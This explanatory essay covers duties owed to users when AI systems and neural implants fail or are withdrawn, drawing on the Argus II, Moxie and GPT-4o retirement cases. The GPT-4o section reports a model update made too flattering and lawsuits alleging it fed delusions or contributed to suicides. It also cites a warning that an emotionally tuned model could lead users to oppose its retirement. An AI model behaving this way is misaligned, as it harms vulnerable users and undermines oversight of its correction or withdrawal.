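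ECRI, a nonprofit that works on patient safety, has collected reports of problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*). The service is free and confidential. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

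ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. About 11 people (9%) said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents, not error rates, and the survey is too small to represent all hospitals. The unsure group is perhaps the most worrying, because people whose job is safety could not tell whether their AI tools had made a mistake.

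Many incidents also go unreported in voluntary systems. TechTarget (2026) reports that ECRI attributes this to overly complicated reporting systems and staff's fear of blame. If staff report one incident in twenty, six reports represent about 120 incidents. Even the true number would mean little without knowing how often people used the tool, since 120 errors would be alarming in 1,000 uses but might not be in ten million.

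Reports would be more useful if they recorded whether the device detected the fault, how long the switch took, how long the fallback lasted and what people did. They should also include cases in which the fallback worked, because investigators can't calculate a failure rate from failures alone. Manufacturers could supply much of this automatically from their logs.

ECRI directs its appeal to healthcare providers, health systems and clinicians. A blind person whose app misjudged a road, or someone whose companion chatbot failed on a bad night, may never tell a clinician. Makers of these products could add a button for reporting a wrong or missing answer and share the reports with an independent body like ECRI.

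## What is owed when a system is withdrawn for good

A fallback supports the user until the main system returns, but a withdrawn system never returns. The user needs a replacement, or a way to keep the old system running without its maker. Some users can have neither and need help living without the system.

### The Argus II retinal implant

Second Sight Medical Products made the Argus II for people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited eye disease. A camera in the user's glasses sent video to a processing unit, which reduced each picture to 60 pixels. The glasses transmitted the pattern to an implant in the eye, where electrodes stimulated the retina. Users saw only patches of light and dark, but that was enough for some everyday tasks. In Science Friday's *Blind Patients With Eye Implant Left In The Dark* (2022), a radio interview based on an investigation by the magazine IEEE Spectrum,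 recipient Terry Byland says he could stay between the white lines of a crosswalk.

More than 350 people received the Argus II implant. In July 2019, Second Sight told them that it would stop making the device but that support would continue unchanged for years. In March 2020 it ran out of money, laid off more than 80 of its 108 employees and sold its equipment. It did not tell the users. One of them, Ross Doerr, had concluded that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". He found out about the layoffs when he phoned his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job.

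Second Sight still had some spare glasses and processing units, but most users seem to have learned this only after reporters started asking questions. Fierce Biotech's *Fantastic technology and a lousy company* describes a user whose processing unit shattered in November 2020 and who had to find a refurbished one through other people. Nobody can repair the part inside the eye. If it fails, the user can have surgery to remove it or leave it in place, where it may cause medical complications or interfere with MRI scans.

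Doerr had a more urgent problem than lost upgrades. His doctor wanted an MRI scan to check for a brain tumour, and he could not find out whether the scan was safe with his implant. A technical file and one person to answer the phone would have solved this, and would have cost far less than repairing or replacing implants.

Another recipient, Barbara Campbell, was in a New York subway station in 2013 when her implant suddenly shut down and she lost her artificial sight. Second Sight was still supporting the Argus II at the time, so her case shows how abruptly the implant can stop working, not the effects of withdrawing support.

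Second Sight narrowly avoided bankruptcy, and by November 2020 it had resumed studies of a newer implant that goes on the brain. In 2022 it merged with a company that makes drug implants. The vision business, now called Cortigent, had seven employees according to MedTech Dive, and has acknowledged that the layoffs made it harder to support existing users. In March 2026 its parent, Vivani Medical (2026), was still trying to turn it into a separate listed company. Second Sight could plausibly say in March 2020 that it had no money for Argus II users, but once it was paying for new research, it was choosing to leave them without repairs.

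Other patients will soon face the same question. Landymore (2026), in *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*, reports that the startup Science Corp has received approval to sell a vision-restoring implant in Europe.

### The Moxie robot

Moxie, a robot that talked and played with children, relied on servers run by its maker, Embodied. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because its lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. In its *Closing FAQs*, the company warned that Moxie would probably stop working within days. It offered no refunds, though it hoped to give priority to purchases from the previous 30 days if somebody bought the company. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lender. Embodied described the few days' warning as a courtesy because its terms of service let it end the service without notice.

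Embodied also gave parents a letter to help them explain the closure to their children. This was considerate, but by then the company had no support staff left to answer questions.

Embodied told owners in its FAQ that nobody could replicate the cloud services locally. This proved wrong when OpenMoxie, a later piece of software, let owners run the robot from their own equipment. But someone had to set up and maintain the software, and a child whose parents couldn't do this still lost the robot. Embodied could have built and tested an on-device backup before it sold the first Moxie, which would also have covered ordinary outages.

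### GPT-4o

OpenAI released the AI model GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored it as an option. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen.

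OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models now offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users, and the figure does not measure how heavily they depended on the model.

Lai (2026) studied the first removal in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, a paper presented at the CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The paper covers 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, 27% described an emotional attachment, and 6% described both. Most of the remaining posts fitted none of the study's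 categories. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another regretted not having a chance to say goodbye.

Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned private complaints into protest. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. In the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced", 51.6% made such demands. How often posts expressed grief or betrayal did not clearly differ between those that mentioned losing a choice and those that didn't.

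This supports the theory less than it seems to. Lai used separate word lists for lost choice and for rights, but someone who complains about losing a choice is close to claiming a right to it. The posts came from only 381 accounts, nearly four each on average, so a few busy users could have a large influence. Lai acknowledges that people may exaggerate for an audience, and that the study covers one platform, one language and nine days. The study is good evidence that some people grieved, but it gives no evidence of how many ChatGPT users did or for how long.

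Wu's study is much larger, covering 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages, up to the end of March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the withdrawn model, to classify the posts. People made a specific demand in 27,560 of them. In 46% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or answer for them, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. They asked for a fairer transition in about 12%, and for compensation or another specific remedy in only 1%. The protesters evidently wanted an explanation far more than compensation. However, Wu has not finished checking the classifications and has published no reliability figures for the demands.

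### When the same system harms some users and supports others

Possible harm to users gave OpenAI a reason to retire GPT-4o that did not apply to the Argus II or Moxie. In April 2025 it withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Families have since sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o contributed to suicides or fed delusions. Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is, but the allegations are serious enough that the wishes of attached users can't be the only consideration in whether to retire the model.

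In one post in Lai's study, a user credits GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. That claim and those in the lawsuits can both be true, because a warm and agreeable reply may comfort a lonely person and confirm a deluded person's beliefs. Users can't always tell which is happening to them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions may lead them to oppose its retirement. If so, the protest is poor evidence that GPT-4o was good for the protesters, but their distress at losing it would still be real.

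A maker in this position has to compare the harm from keeping the model a little longer with the harm from removing it suddenly. A gradual withdrawal over d days is better if:

d × r < s − g

Here r is the chance per day that the model seriously harms a remaining user, s is the chance that a sudden withdrawal seriously harms a user, and g is the chance that a gradual withdrawal does. If r were one in ten million, 60 more days would harm about six people per million users. To reduce serious harm overall, the gradual withdrawal would have to spare more than six people per million from the harm a sudden one would cause. Neither Lai nor Wu measured any of these rates. OpenAI could better estimate r because it has the conversations.

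By the same comparison, if r is high, as it would be for a model that regularly encouraged suicide, the maker should turn the model off the same day and put its effort into supporting the users. At lower levels of danger, it could first close the model to new users, who have not yet become attached to it. It could also send risky conversations to a safer model, as OpenAI did, although in Wu's study 21% of the posts that made a specific demand objected to such changes in the model's behaviour.

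### Notice, tapering and human support

Notice is useful if it gives people time to find a replacement and learn to use it while the old system still works. For a companion chatbot, a maker could announce the shutdown three months ahead and offer the old and new models side by side. It could then reduce users' daily time with the old model in steps and let them download their conversations. Lai recommends archives, optional access to the old model and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

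Moving a companion to another service will not help everyone. Lai describes Banks's earlier study of the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. Some users thought of their companion as portable and tried to recreate it on another service. Those who thought it belonged to that app grieved as though somebody had died. The user who lost Rui would probably have found little comfort in an exported file.

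Human support means trained people who can talk to users in distress and refer them to local services. Suppose 100,000 people lose a model and 1% each need an hour of support. That is 1,000 hours, or a month's work for about six full-time staff. A large company can afford this, but a company closing because it has run out of money can't, so it has to arrange the support in advance.

Users had 15 days' warning of GPT-4o's second withdrawal and practically none of the first, so comparing the two offers a crude test of the effect of notice. Wu found that posting peaked around the second withdrawal. This does not show that notice made things worse, because posts measure protest rather than distress, the second withdrawal was final, and two weeks gave people time to organise. Neither Wu nor Lai tested whether withdrawing a system gradually or providing human support helps.

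A maker could run a better test by choosing at random which users lose a model after the planned two weeks and which keep it for three months, then asking both groups about their sleep, mood and use of other support. Nobody would get less notice than the maker already intended. The test would be unethical only if the model were too dangerous to keep running.

There is direct evidence that suddenly stopping an implant can do harm. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of deep brain stimulation, which uses electrodes in the brain to treat conditions such as tremor or obsessive-compulsive disorder. When a battery ran out or someone switched the device off, symptoms rebounded and were sometimes worse than before treatment. This evidence is a strong reason to replace a battery before it runs out. It does not prove that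 reducing the stimulation slowly would prevent a rebound, and it is no guide to how people react to losing a chatbot.

### Neuroabandonment

The Argus II is one of several neural implants that have been abandoned. *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned*, a 2025 comment in Nature Medicine by Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues, lists eight cases and introduces the term "neuroabandonment" for the premature end of a neural implant and the support around it. They argue that this is worse than losing most other treatments, because tissue grows around the electrodes, which makes removal riskier with time, and because an implant that affects movement, speech or mood can become part of a person's sense of who they are.

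| Company | Purpose of the implant | Recipients | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroControl | Hand movement after spinal injury | Over 250 | Closed in 2001 |
| NeuroVista | Predicting seizures | 15 | Went bankrupt in 2013, and recipients were told to have the implant removed |
| Retina Implant | Partial sight | 38 | Closed in 2019 |
| Nuvectra | Pain relief | Over 3,000 | Went bankrupt in 2019 |
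| Autonomic Technologies | Relief of cluster headaches | Over 700 | Collapsed in late 2019, and users lost the software that adjusts the implant |
| EndoStim | Digestive disorders | Not stated | Ended support in January 2020 but later emerged from insolvency |
| Second Sight | Partial sight | About 350 | Laid off most of its staff in 2020 |
| Stimwave | Pain relief | Thousands | Went bankrupt in 2022 |

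Patients can't use the list to estimate how likely abandonment is, because it leaves out the companies that survived. Kouvas and colleagues say that nobody has yet analysed past failures systematically. Two of the researchers co-founded neurotechnology companies, which gives them useful experience but also an interest in their recommendation that regulation should stay "realistic for industry".

Markus Möllmann-Bohle, a former patient of Autonomic Technologies, still uses his implant. He is an electrical engineer and, according to Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land*, keeps it working himself with great effort. For most of the other users, the device stopped working long ago and the severe pain came back.

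### How long the duty lasts

The bioethicist Joseph Fins proposes a principle of non-abandonment. *The ethics of explantation* quotes his view that once a trial participant has an implant, the investigators and sponsors owe them ongoing care and must pay for it. However, the same paper cites a report that most sponsors of brain-implant trials do not pay for a rechargeable battery or for removing the device.

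*Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank* describes a narrower duty. It summarises a definition of abandonment, agreed by a group of interested parties, that includes failing to give reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime. A company can plan and budget for a fixed period, but a patient may live for decades after it ends. Mandara (2021), in *Lifelong Care begins at the end*, imagines the last baby in the world to receive a cochlear implant, a device that restores hearing. She might need support for about 100 years, continuing long after the technology has become obsolete and its makers have disappeared.

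A company can credibly promise to support a system for its labelled lifetime, but not for a century. A public body would have to take over when that lifetime ends. The label must be accurate, because a maker could otherwise reduce its duty by stating a shorter lifetime.

### What a bankrupt firm can owe

Sandberg, in *Your eyes will be discontinued*, objects that telling a bankrupt company to support its implants is no use. A duty requires the ability to fulfil it, and a company with no money or staff lacks that ability.

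This objection holds once a company is bankrupt, but it does not excuse the company from preparing while it still had money. It also does not apply to a solvent company such as OpenAI, and it stopped applying to Second Sight once that company was paying for new research.

Kouvas and colleagues suggest dedicated funds, money held by a third party, or compulsory insurance. If a small team costs $1 million a year and has to support an implant for 20 years, the maker must set aside $20 million, ignoring interest and inflation. That is about $57,000 per recipient if 350 people have the implant, but under $7,000 if 3,000 do. A requirement to set this money aside would therefore fall hardest on makers of implants for rare conditions, whose patients often have no other treatment.

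Insurance spreads this cost. If one maker in five fails, the expected cost for the smaller company drops to about $11,400 per recipient, plus the insurer's expenses. But companies tend to fail around the same time. Five of the eight in the table closed, collapsed or stopped supporting users in 2019 or 2020. An insurer that had planned for occasional, unrelated failures could have run out of money too. A public guarantee behind the insurance would cover this risk.

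Saver and Saver (2026) accept that abandonment is a hazard but warn that special rules for neural implants may deter too much development. The $57,000 figure shows how that could happen. A reasonable compromise would start with the cheapest protections, which include a technical file for hospitals, a stock of external parts, a contact who can answer medical questions, and money to remove the device. Keeping the implant working for decades costs far more, and public money should cover part of that cost if society wants treatments for rare conditions.

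### Releasing the software

Sandberg's main proposal is a strong right to repair that would make technical information and software available to others if the maker fails. Nuvectra's case came close to this, because the company that bought Nuvectra's intellectual property later made the technical information available to other companies seeking approval for similar devices.

A maker can deposit its code, designs and signing keys with a third party, who releases them if the maker closes. This helps only if somebody can use them, and Sandberg notes that a complex device may still be too expensive for patients or their associations to maintain. Shared technical standards would make it easier for another company to take over, which is one reason Kouvas and colleagues recommend them.

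How much releasing software helps also depends on the system. Released software kept Moxie usable because the robot's hardware still worked. It could help someone build a new processing unit for the Argus II but could not repair electrodes inside an eye. Some users wanted OpenAI to publish GPT-4o so they could run it themselves, but this might do harm, because anyone, including the people the model might endanger, could then use it without OpenAI's safeguards. A maker that withdraws a system because it is dangerous therefore has a good reason not to release it, and a stronger duty to offer notice and support.

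Abandoned implants also pose a security risk. Kouvas and colleagues point out that an abandoned device no longer gets updates, so any flaws remain open to attack. Publishing the code would let volunteers find those flaws, but attackers could find them too. The third party could reduce this risk by giving the code only to approved repairers.

### Consent to the risk of abandonment

Kouvas wants consent forms for implant trials to state the risk of abandonment, and Sandberg argues that consent should cover the economic side of a device as well as its medical effects. A useful form would state how long the maker will provide support, who pays for batteries and removal, and how much money the maker has already set aside.

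A trial participant who accepts that an implant may not work has not thereby accepted that it may work and then stop for lack of a battery. Some developers think participants do already accept this risk. In *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer calls the lack of access after an early trial a grey area, because researchers tell participants many times that they may not benefit. But losing a working implant can be worse than never benefiting from one, because the person has rebuilt their life around the benefit. Another developer in the same study recalls the shock of a paralysed participant who had to give up an exoskeleton when the trial ended.

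Consent also cannot repair anything. Someone with severe depression and no other treatment left may agree to any terms. Disclosure is necessary, but a maker should not be able to use it in place of a fund.

### What the courts and the law require

US courts have given trial participants little help. Foulkes and colleagues describe several cases in which people with Parkinson's disease sued the drug company Amgen after it ended a trial and stopped supplying the treatment. In *Abney v. Amgen*, the court found no enforceable contract because Amgen was not a party to the consent form. It also found that Amgen had made no clear promise and was not bound by the researchers' assurances. Foulkes and colleagues argue that brain implants deserve different treatment because they are invasive and create dependence, but no US court has yet recognised a general right to continued access. A participant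 is safer with a written promise from the company that will pay.

Ethical codes go further. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on medical research, says that sponsors, researchers and governments should arrange access before a trial starts. The US National Institutes of Health requires long-term care plans for some of its grants. In an international survey of people running neural-implant trials, 88% said they included such plans in their ethics submissions and 77% in their consent forms, but a plan may still fail if it isn't funded.

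States may owe patients more than regulation. The University of Cape Town's *Who Cleans Up After Failed Implants?* (2025) asks whether a state that paid for an implant should also pay for monitoring and repairs. The case for this is strongest where safety is at stake, because a public hospital will have to treat a patient whose implant is infected or broken anyway, and it will do so better if someone has kept the implant's technical file.

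The binding rules on discontinuation are narrower. Since January 2025, Article 10a of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required manufacturers to give warning before they interrupt or end the supply of a device if this could seriously harm patients. They must give this warning about six months ahead, unless circumstances are exceptional. It goes to authorities, hospitals and suppliers, not directly to patients. The article concerns supply, so it may not help someone who already has an implant when the maker ends software support.

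Users of companion AI have even less protection. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but it sets no notice period for withdrawing a chatbot. An operator could comply and still end the service overnight, when some of those users may most need the procedure.
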